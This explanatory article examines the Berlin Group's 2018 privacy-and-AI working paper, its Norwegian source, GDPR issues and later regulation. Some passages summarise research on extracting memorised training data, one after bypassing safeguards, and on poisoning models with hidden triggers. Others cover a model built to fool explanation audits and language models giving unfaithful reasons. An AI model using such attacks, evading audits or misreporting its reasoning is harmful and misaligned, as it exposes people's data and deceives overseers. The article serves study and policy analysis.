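# The Berlin Group's 2018 working paper on privacy and artificial intelligence

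## What the working paper is and where it came from

The International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications' *Working Paper on Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* is a 17-page document about what happens to personal data when organisations build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In 87 numbered paragraphs, the group explains how machine learning works, sets out where it strains the principles of data protection law, and recommends what developers, suppliers, user organisations and regulators should do. The group adopted the text at a meeting on 29 and 30 November 2018. Much of the paper's legal vocabulary comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied for six months by then.

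### The Berlin Group

Almost everyone calls the working group the Berlin Group, after the city whose data protection commissioner started it in 1983 within the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the forum of the world's privacy regulators. The group originally worked on telecommunications. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, says in *International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications (Berlin Group)* that the group turned to internet privacy in the early 1990s. The group has since changed the last word of its name from "Telecommunications" to "Technology".

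Most members are data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that supervise how organisations handle personal data. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) also lists government agencies, international organisations, non-governmental organisations and academics in *Berlin Group*. The Berlin commissioner, who in 2018 was Maja Smoltczyk, chaired the group from the start. In March 2021 the chair passed to Ulrich Kelber, then the federal commissioner, and it has stayed with the federal office. The group is still active. It adopted a paper on large language models in 2024, which BfDI announced in *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024), and later one on brain-connected devices, which BfDI reported in *Berlin Group presents working paper with recommendations on neurotechnologies* (2025).

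The group issues "Common Positions" and "Working Papers", which UODO describes as recommendations. None of them is law. Ignoring the working paper breaks no rule in itself, but a company that does so may well break the GDPR, and the authority that investigates may have been present when the group adopted the paper. Any force the paper has comes from showing how a number of enforcers read their own principles at the end of 2018.

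### Adoption, release and an abstention

The Berlin Group adopted the working paper at its 64th meeting, in Queenstown, New Zealand. The official release came more than five months later, on 9 May 2019. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had reported the adoption on 7 May in *International Privacy Experts Adopt Recommendations for AI, Location Tracking* (2019). EPIC pointed to the paper's overlap with the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which it was promoting as a basis for American federal legislation. The overlap is not a coincidence, since the working paper cites those guidelines in footnote 23.

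Canada's federal privacy commissioner abstained from the paper's adoption, according to the first footnote, which is attached to the title. The paper gives no reason for the abstention, and neither does *Privacy Law Reform* (2019), the 2018–2019 annual report of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The report's chapter on cooperation covers shared investigations and a United Nations counter-terrorism meeting in December 2018, but not the Berlin Group.

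The Canadian office's abstention is odd, because five weeks earlier it had co-sponsored the commissioners' conference's declaration on AI. The German version, *Erklärung zu Ethik und Datenschutz im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2018), lists the office among the sponsors. A general reluctance to endorse principles for AI therefore seems an unlikely motive. The office may have objected to a particular passage or had some procedural difficulty with signing, but both explanations are guesses.

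### The Norwegian text underneath

Large parts of the working paper come from *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018), a report that Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, had already written ten months before the Queenstown meeting. The report is dated January 2018, and the legal news site CR-online, in *Norwegian Report on Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, gives 2 February as its publication date.

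The working paper borrows from the Norwegian authority's text, starting with the first sentence. The Norwegian authority opened by calling AI "high on the agenda in most sectors due to its potential for" better services, commercial breakthroughs and financial gains. The working paper calls AI "high on the agenda of most sectors" because of its "perceived potential" for the same three things, in the same order. The Berlin Group evidently added "perceived" to distance itself a little from the promotional claim.

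Both texts make the same two points about decision trees, which are simple models that reach a result through a chain of branching choices. A person can trace the criteria behind a result, but this gets harder as the tree grows. Both begin the second point with "With increasing amounts of data, however, a point will be reached". The passages on federated learning, a technique for training a shared model on many phones without collecting the users' data, match even more closely. Each has seven sentences, and the only difference is that the Berlin Group changed "client" to "client unit".

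A shared mistake is perhaps better evidence than any of this. Both documents date a Microsoft victory in an image recognition competition to 2016, but both cite a Microsoft blog post whose web address dates the post to December 2015.

None of the working paper's 31 footnotes credits the Norwegian report. The Norwegian delegation probably brought its own recent text to the group, which would account for everything above and would be innocent, since public authorities often reuse one another's prose. Datatilsynet wrote in its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2018*, that it had been active in the Berlin Group that year and had helped to get a "resolution" on artificial intelligence adopted. It described the commissioners' declaration under a separate heading, so the "resolution" must be the working paper. Datatilsynet did not claim to have drafted the paper.

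The borrowing matters for how much weight the document can bear. Where the two texts agree on a technical point, they are one opinion and not two. The places where the Berlin Group changed its source are more informative:

- The Norwegian authority covered four challenges: fairness, purpose limitation, data minimisation and transparency. The Berlin Group added sections on consent, sensitive inferences, re-identification (linking data that seemed anonymous back to a person) and security.
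- The Norwegian authority reasoned that a deep-learning model holds only numerical values, so nobody should be able to retrieve personal data from it. The Berlin Group disagreed. In paragraph 50 it described researchers who copied a model and then forced it to produce examples of the data it had learned from.
- The Norwegian authority warned that it had not evaluated its list of privacy-protecting techniques in practice, and that some were perhaps unsuitable for the time being. The Berlin Group took over much of the list and left the warning out.

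That last change is a loss, because someone who reads only the working paper will think the techniques are more ready for use than the people who first described them thought they were.

### What the paper covers and what it leaves out

In paragraph 5, the Berlin Group names three ways AI can involve personal data. Developers use personal data to train a system. Organisations apply a trained system to personal data, for instance to make a decision about someone. AI can also extract personal data from data sets that "superficially appear not to contain personal data". The Berlin Group introduces these with "such as", so the list is open-ended, but it covers most of what the paper discusses.

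The intended readers, listed in paragraph 6, are developers of AI systems, system providers, organisations that buy and use the systems, and data protection authorities. A footnote distinguishes developers, who do research and development, from providers, who build on technology that others developed. In data protection terms, a provider may be only a supplier, or it may be a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data and so has the main legal duties. The Norwegian authority had also promised recommendations for end users. The Berlin Group's paper has none, so its intended readers do not include the people whose data is at stake, although it discusses them throughout.

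The group says in paragraphs 4 and 26 that ethics is out of scope, but it calls for "privacy and ethics by design" in paragraph 62 and for an independent ethics review of AI systems in paragraph 63. It also acknowledges in a footnote that the paper touches on questions of fairness and ethics. In practice, the exclusion means that the group offers no ethical theory of its own and does not discuss harms with no link to personal data, such as job losses.

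The other exclusion, of "general AI", has aged worse. In paragraph 8 the group describes general AI as one system that can solve different types of problems, much as a human brain does, calls it an unsolved challenge, and declines to address it. This was sensible in 2018, when the Norwegian authority thought such systems were probably several decades away. Today a single large language model translates, writes software and answers medical questions, which is close to the description in paragraph 8. Whether such models count as "general AI" in the group's sense depends on the definition, and the group warns in paragraph 7 that AI has no universally accepted definition. But anyone who applies the paper to these models is applying it to something the group did not have in mind.

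### How a model learns

An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote, whereas in machine learning a statistical procedure derives the rule from examples that a person supplies. The resulting model takes in new data and returns a result, such as a label, a score or a probability. In paragraph 12, the Berlin Group distinguishes three main forms of learning.

*Supervised learning* uses labelled examples. For example, a bank might have records of 10,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The bank's staff choose the features that the model may use, such as income, debts and age. The Norwegian authority gives 80/20 as the usual split, so the staff use 8,000 loans for training and set aside 2,000 for testing. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels on the 8,000 loans as closely as possible. The staff then use the model to predict the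 outcomes of the other 2,000 loans and compare the predictions with what the borrowers did.

If the model is right about 99% of the training loans but only 70% of the others, it has overfitted, meaning it has learned the quirks of particular borrowers instead of what generally comes before a default. The remedy is to change something and train it again. Once the results are good enough, the bank runs the model on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The bank has then used personal data twice, first from past borrowers to train the model and then from applicants to assess them. The past borrowers may never learn that their records help decide other people's applications.

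*Unsupervised learning* sorts unlabelled data into clusters by similarity. Given pictures of cats and dogs, it may produce one cluster of each, without indicating which animal is which. Both authorities note as a weakness that the model can only use the clusters it found in training. If the data describes people, someone unlike anybody in the training data may land in a group where they do not belong, or in none.

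*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The system acts, gets feedback on how well the action served a goal, and adjusts. It may need little collected data or none. The Norwegian authority's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and after 40 days won 100–0 against an earlier version that had first trained on 30,000 games. The example is less reassuring for privacy than it looks, because a program can generate its own training data in a game with fixed rules but not in a loan market.

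Large language models do not fit this scheme well. They learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, so the text provides the right answers and nobody has to label it. This removes a practical limit on how much data a developer can use.

Models also differ in structure. A decision tree is a chain of choices that a person can follow. A neural network consists of many simple units that combine their inputs using numerical weights. Training sets these weights by working backwards from errors in the output. The large number of weights is one source of the black box problem, the difficulty of finding out how a system reached a result.

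The Norwegian authority calls a model static if it stays fixed after launch and dynamic if it keeps learning from the data it handles, as a card-fraud detector might when customers' spending habits change. A dynamic model uses each new customer's data both to produce a result and to develop the product.

### The principles at stake

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names and combinations of details that single somebody out. Article 5 sets out the principles that govern all processing of such data. The Berlin Group, writing for readers well beyond Europe, states the main principles in general terms and mentions the GDPR mostly in footnotes.

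| Principle | What it demands | Where it figures in the working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A legal basis for the processing | Paragraph 76 |
| Fairness | Respect for people's interests and reasonable expectations | Paragraphs 28 and 52 |
| Transparency | Openness about how organisations use the data | Paragraphs 38–43 and 57–60 |
| Purpose limitation | No reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one | Paragraphs 35–37 and 80 |
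| Data minimisation | Only the data necessary for the purpose | Paragraphs 33–34, 71 and 81 |
| Accuracy | Correct and, where needed, up-to-date data | Paragraphs 68–69 and 79 |
| Storage limitation | No keeping of identifiable data for longer than necessary | Paragraph 60, in passing |
| Security | Adequate protection of the data | Paragraphs 48–50 |
| Accountability | Compliance that the controller can prove | Paragraphs 53–56 |

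In paragraph 38 the group describes data protection as largely people's right to decide how others use information about them. This is another sentence that closely matches one in the Norwegian report, and it somewhat overstates people's control. The GDPR lets organisations process personal data without consent on several grounds, including when a contract with the person requires it. Datatilsynet was itself leading the work on European guidelines about that ground in 2018. Much of the data that goes into AI systems is therefore processed on a legal basis other than the person's own decision, so people depend more on the limits on purpose and quantity for protection.

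## Machine learning's demand for personal data

In paragraphs 33 to 37, the Berlin Group argues that developers will be tempted to give a machine learning system as much data as they can, in the hope of finding new connections and getting more precise results. The group calls this "data maximisation". If the data is personal, this contradicts the principle of data minimisation. Developers will also be tempted to use information collected for another purpose, which can breach the principle of purpose limitation.

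### How much data is necessary

More data usually makes a better model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compared two language models trained with about the same amount of computing. The model with a quarter as many weights, trained on over four times as much text, did better across a wide range of tests.

But each extra batch of data tends to help less than the one before. In *Artificial intelligence and privacy*, the Norwegian authority therefore suggested starting with a small data set and plotting the model's accuracy as more data is added. Once the curve flattens, the developer has little reason to collect more. The authority added that data quality and the choice of features can matter more than volume. Norway's tax administration tested about 500 variables for a model that selects tax returns to check, and kept only 30. The Berlin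 Group's paper left out the learning curve and the tax example, which makes the conflict look more absolute than it is.

It is harder to define "necessary." A lender whose stated purpose is to predict as accurately as possible can justify using any data that improves its predictions slightly. The Norwegian authority thought that what counts as necessary should depend on the use, so a developer could go further in using personal data to diagnose a fatal illness than to target advertisements. It also asked whether a model needs to do better than a person who gets the same task right 75% of the time. In paragraph 34, the Berlin Group asks only for a balance between benefits and risks, without specifying when a developer should stop adding data.

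### Reusing old data

In the Berlin Group's example of reuse (paragraph 36), people agree to voice recordings so that a company can improve its voice-operated devices. Someone then uses the recordings to train an algorithm that predicts a speaker's health.

Paragraph 80 requires organisations to assess case by case whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR's preamble lists the factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data and the consequences for the person. All of these weigh against reusing the voice recordings. Somebody who asks a speaker for the weather does not expect the recording to be used for a diagnosis, and health information can affect insurance or employment. The company would almost certainly need fresh consent.

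The Berlin Group does not mention a large exception for scientific research. The GDPR treats further use of data for this purpose as compatible with the original one, with safeguards. The Norwegian authority noted that, under the preamble, research broadly includes privately funded technological development. A company could therefore argue that training the health model is research, although using the finished model to assess customers would not be. This distinction is harder to make for a model that keeps learning from each person it assesses.

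Purpose limitation is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. The Berlin Group set "general AI" aside, and in paragraph 70 it asks developers to define their purposes clearly, giving the example of training a system to improve face recognition. The developer of a large language model cannot list what customers will do with it. The principle excludes almost nothing if "training a general-purpose model" counts as a purpose, but if the developer must name every eventual use in advance, nobody can lawfully train such a model on personal data. In its 2024 guidance, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took a middle position by accepting a purpose that specifies the type of model and its technically feasible capabilities. This gives people some information but hardly limits what the developer can do.

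Much of the training text also comes from the open web, where people wrote it for other readers. According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, the companies respond that they use only published material and need it to train their models. Their argument is about access, but in paragraph 80 the Berlin Group asks about the context in which people provided the data, and even public posts can have such a context.

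### What a refusal protects

In paragraphs 44 and 46, the Berlin Group argues that data from people who consent can reveal facts about people who do not. Suppose that 5,000 customers of a shop share their health records, and that 180 of the 200 who buy a certain combination of products have diabetes. The shop can then estimate a 90% chance of diabetes for anyone else who buys the same products, including a customer who refused to share her records.

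A shopper's refusal to disclose a sensitive fact still has some legal effect when the shop can infer it from her purchases. The shop needs a legal basis to analyse those purchases, and the Norwegian data protection authority reasons that inferring sensitive facts brings the same duties as collecting them directly. But she can't object to the inference until she finds out about it, and she may not know that the shop has a fact she never gave it.

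Statisticians could make inferences like this long before machine learning, but the clues can now be more ordinary. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Michal Kosinski, David Stilwell and Thore Graepel (2013), used Facebook "likes" to distinguish gay from straight men. Given a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly ranked the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. The Norwegian authority described this as predicting orientation with 88% accuracy, which is a stronger claim. When one group is much smaller than the other, a model with that score can still mislabel many people.

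Language models need even less preparation. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The Norwegian Board of Technology gives the example of a writer who mentions missing the morning tram, which suggests that they are in Europe.

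### Re-identification

Combining data sets weakens anonymity because a few details together can single out one person. For example, a hospital file in a town of 30,000 people might omit names but give each patient's sex and date of birth. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and 80 birth years make 58,400 possible combinations. If the residents are spread evenly over them, about 60% share their combination with nobody else. Anyone who has a list of residents' names with the same details can then identify many of the patients.

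In paragraph 47 the Berlin Group gives two reasons why AI increases the risk of re-identification. Algorithms can uncover identifying characteristics in data that seems innocuous, and a company that holds an "anonymous" data set cannot know what other data sets it could be matched against. A later study supports this warning. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to real identities. Their system found up to 68% of the true matches when it was set so that 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none.

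### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model contains personal data, everyone who stores or distributes the model is processing that data, and the people it describes may be able to demand its erasure. A digital photograph also consists of numerical values, so the Norwegian authority's argument that nobody could retrieve training data from numerical values does not hold.

The Berlin Group's warning in paragraph 50 relies on a *Wired* article about copying models. A footnote to paragraph 47 covers the risk to training data, citing *Algorithms that remember* (2018) by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards, which discusses two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in that data, for instance because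 the model is unusually confident about examples it was trained on. *Algorithms that remember* argues that a model open to such attacks may itself count as personal data.

Later research on memorisation, a model's capacity to reproduce its training data, mostly supports the Berlin Group. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text instead, some of it copied from the training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96% of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

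A novel that appears all over the web is easier for a model to memorize than most training text. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may run to tens of terabytes, so it cannot store most of that text word for word. A single post by an ordinary person is probably safe from being memorized, but nobody can guarantee this for any given post.

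Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a large language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, instead required a case-by-case assessment in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract that data from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

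Given the extraction results, developers of large language models will struggle to meet this test. A model with a few dozen weights and millions of training records is much more likely to pass. The outcome matters greatly to developers who trained unlawfully, because the EDPB accepts that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model. If a model is not anonymous, erasing personal data from it is difficult. The Norwegian Board of Technology cites Microsoft's comparison with removing an ingredient from a baked cake, and describes techniques for making a model "unlearn" data as very immature.

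### Attacks on the system

The Berlin Group also treats AI as an ordinary security problem, since large stores of personal data attract thieves. In paragraph 48 it adds the more specific risk that outsiders may feed malicious data to a system while it learns. As an example, it says that researchers in one study slightly modified the images used to train a road-sign recogniser, which then misread almost all signs.

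In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and showed it to an image-recognition system. They did not alter the system's training images. The system misread the sign as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

The error matters because the two kinds of attack need different defences. Checking every training image will stop a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, but it won't stop an attack that uses stickers. Poisoning is still a real danger. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg (2017) had demonstrated it with road signs in *BadNets*, and perhaps the group confused the two studies. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that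 about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes.

### Techniques for using less personal data

In paragraph 71 the Berlin Group names four techniques that may help developers to minimise personal data.

*Generative adversarial networks* produce synthetic data. One network generates examples, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and this competition improves both. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, have largely replaced these networks for generating images. Synthetic data is now common, and language models generate much of it. But a generator must be trained on real data, and it can leak that data. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso found that synthetic data sets either failed to prevent attacks on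 privacy or lost much of their usefulness.

*Transfer learning* adapts an existing model to a new task, and it has been far more successful than one would expect from the paper. Most organisations that build on a language model now start from one that somebody else trained. The Norwegian Board of Technology mentions Norway's National Library, which adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper with Norwegian text and speech. The adapting organisation needs much less data, but the original developer may have used an enormous amount, so the technique partly shifts the demand for data to the original developer. The adapted model can also memorise the smaller data set.

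*Matrix capsules* are groups of artificial neurons that represent an object together with the angle it is seen from. Geoffrey Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst (2018) reported 45% fewer errors than the previous best result on a standard set of images of toys. The technique never became widely used, and large models today use other designs.

In *federated learning*, each phone sends the server only its changes to the model. Suppose that one of a model's weights is 2.0. A phone with 100 records calculates a change of +0.4, and a phone with 300 records calculates −0.2. The server weights each change by the number of records:

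(100 × 0.4 + 300 × −0.2) / 400 = −0.05

The new weight is 1.95, and the server has received none of the 400 records. Google uses the method to improve word prediction on its phone keyboard, though developers still train the largest models on data they hold centrally.

The changes can still reveal data, because each phone calculates them from its own records. In a simple linear model with one training record, the change to each weight equals the change to the model's constant term multiplied by the person's value for that feature. If the constant changes by 0.02 and the weight for age by 0.84, the person is 0.84 / 0.02 = 42 years old. Larger models and bigger batches make the data harder to recover, but attackers can search for data that would have produced the changes they observe. Giving the server only the sum of many phones' changes reveals much less.

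The Norwegian Data Protection Authority later examined federated learning with Finterai, a start-up that wanted banks to detect money laundering together without sharing customer data. Each bank had too few criminal transactions to learn from alone. The authority's *Finterai* report concludes that the method reduces data sharing. But requiring every bank to hold the same categories of data could conflict with data minimisation, since the banks' customers pose different risks. The authority considered the risk of someone reconstructing personal data from the trained models low but hard to evaluate.

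The Norwegian report had also described two techniques that the Berlin Group left out. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that no single person's data makes much difference to a result. Formally, take any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with a relaxed version of this guarantee. Google's researchers detected no memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

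*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data. For example, someone can combine the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 to get the encrypted form of 8 without learning any of the three numbers. Apple has used it since 2024 to recognise landmarks in people's photos without seeing the photos. It remains far too slow for training large models, and it does not stop a finished model from revealing what it memorised.

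The group may have dropped both because they protect data without reducing the amount, though federated learning does not reduce it either. Leaving out differential privacy now looks like a mistake, because it is the only technique on either list that sets a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about one person.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR to settle some of these questions. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital law, would have made the definition of personal data depend partly on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers can train AI on personal data without consent on the ground of "legitimate interest", which normally requires an organisation to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned.

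The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reversed its position on Article 88c. A draft from April 2026 rejected the clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It was still missing from the draft of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council then restored it as Article 88bis in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October.

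White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. Part of the Commission's idea survives in a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, meaning data whose direct identifiers have been removed or replaced. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. A developer that buys pseudonymised training data could therefore fall outside the GDPR, which makes the evidence on re-identification more important.

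Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would permit. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says it would make AI processing automatically lawful. Cornelißen writes that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legitimate-interest ground the article refers to. Cornelißen's reading seems better, although a company would find it easier to pass this test once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest. noyb also complains that the added right to object already exists. That is true for processing based on legitimate interest, but according to Cornelißen the Council would extend the right to AI processing on any legal basis.

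Cornelißen describes a narrower exception for sensitive data such as health information. The exception allows such data in a training set only if it is there incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that members have tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection, while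 Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda".

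## Opaque systems, automated decisions and bias

Limits on data collection do little to help a rejected loan applicant find out why they were turned down. In paragraph 40, the Berlin Group gives two reasons why an explanation may be unavailable. Companies guard the details of their algorithms as trade secrets, and some algorithms are too complex for their developers to explain exactly how they work. The group calls this the black box problem.

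### Secrecy and complexity

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but a court order cannot make a network with billions of weights understandable.

It is easy to mistake a secret formula for one that is too complex to understand. COMPAS, a commercial tool that the group cites in a footnote, uses a secret formula to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy of about 65% with a simple formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions. A court can therefore get predictions of this quality from a model that people can understand.

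Large neural networks are complex. Their creators understand the training procedure, as the group explains in footnote 16, but struggle to explain why one parameter ended up high and another low. Researchers have since made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps inside a language model and said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

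In paragraphs 41 to 43, the group describes what happens when a company can't or won't explain a decision. The person affected doesn't know what information the company relied on, whether it was accurate, or even whether it was about them, and so has little basis for contesting the decision. Supervisory authorities struggle to audit the system, and bias and tampering are harder to detect. Some uses may also be unlawful, since many countries require a welfare office to explain why it refused a benefit. A Dutch case supported this point in 2020, when the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system for flagging possible welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked.

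The claim about detecting bias is the weakest, because testers can often find bias by comparing a system's results for different people. In the group's own example, in paragraph 19, Google Photos labelled black people as "gorillas" in 2015, an error anyone could see from the output. The fault was evidently harder to repair than to find, as Google responded by blocking the label. When *Wired* tested the service with more than 40,000 images, searches for gorillas returned nothing. The group's claim about poisoned training data is stronger, because a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally until someone uses the trigger.

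### Profiles and decisions

Profiling (paragraph 24) is automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Automated decision-making (paragraph 25) means deciding "without any human involvement". A shop that sorts its customers by likely interests is profiling them even if it never acts on the result, while a speed camera that automatically issues fines makes decisions without profiling drivers.

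The group describes Kreditech, a German company that processed up to 20,000 data points on a loan applicant's social networks, shopping and web use, including information about the applicant's friends. Another company, Lenddo, used location data from applicants' phones to verify where they lived and worked.

The group's reoffending example doesn't fit its own definition of automated decision-making, because a tool such as COMPAS produces a score and a judge passes the sentence. This matters because a legal protection against decisions without human involvement is easy to avoid if a person only has to approve the computer's result.

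Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. A potential weakness is that this right doesn't cover decisions that are only partly automated. It also has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a score to a bank that then refused a loan, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a bank employee formally refuses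 the loan.

In a Dutch case about nominal human review, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Both rulings are more realistic than the definition in paragraph 25, which excludes any decision in which a human takes part.

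### How explanation techniques work

In paragraph 59 the group recommends that systems be as intelligible as possible and describes two specific techniques for explaining individual results.

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (LIME) tests how a model reacts to small changes in its input. If a model labels a photograph "wolf", LIME makes many copies with different patches hidden and records the model's "wolf" score for each. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation is the set of patches that most affect the formula's result.

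LIME's developers tested it on a model they had deliberately trained badly. In the training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Ten of 27 students trusted the model before seeing any explanations, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow.

The group claims that LIME makes it "easy for anyone to comprehend the basis for a decision". This goes too far, because LIME's simple formula only approximates the model's behaviour around one input, and someone can manipulate the resulting explanation. LIME's altered copies often look unlike real data, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this. They built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for real records, but from an irrelevant feature when it detected an altered copy. LIME's explanations then mostly pointed to the irrelevant feature. A company could hide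 discrimination from an auditor this way.

*Counterfactual explanations* describe the smallest change that would have produced a different outcome. Take a lender that measures income and debt in tens of thousands, calculates 2 × income − 3 × debt, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 15,000 scores

2 × 4 − 3 × 1.5 = 3.5

and the lender turns her down. She would pass with an income of 47,500 or with debts of 10,000. The lender can tell her this without disclosing its formula. She can then check whether it used the right figures, and she knows what to change before she applies again.

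In a system this simple, the two explanations reveal more than the lender may want. If the applicant guesses that the lender adds up weighted amounts, she can work out that 7,500 of income counts for as much as 5,000 of debt, and from that she can derive the whole approval rule. Explanations of a model with thousands of variables reveal much less.

A true counterfactual can also hide an unfair rule. Suppose the lender deducts one more point from everyone who lives in a certain district. If the applicant lives there, she scores 2.5, and the lender can truthfully tell her that she would pass with an income of 52,500. With an address elsewhere she would score 3.5 and still fail, so no explanation that changes one thing at a time will mention the district, even though living there adds 5,000 to the income she needs.

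A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. An organisation that asks a chatbot why it rejected an applicant could easily pass on a reason that played no part in the rejection.

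### How much a person must understand

Under paragraph 67, people subject to an automated decision should be able to "fully understand the reasoning behind that decision", in clear and simple language, which is much more than these techniques offer. The applicant in the example could fully understand the lender's formula, but nobody could give her the same understanding of a large neural network, and a complete account of its calculations would be far from simple.

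EU law requires less. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. To find out how the check worked, the customer relied on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm.

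The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, argues that counterfactuals might help meet the ruling's requirements in credit scoring. But as the district example shows, a counterfactual can leave out the fact a person needs to challenge a decision, so a lender that offers only the counterfactuals convenient to it should not pass the Court's test.

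The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. This works for a secret formula but not for a model that the company itself can't explain.

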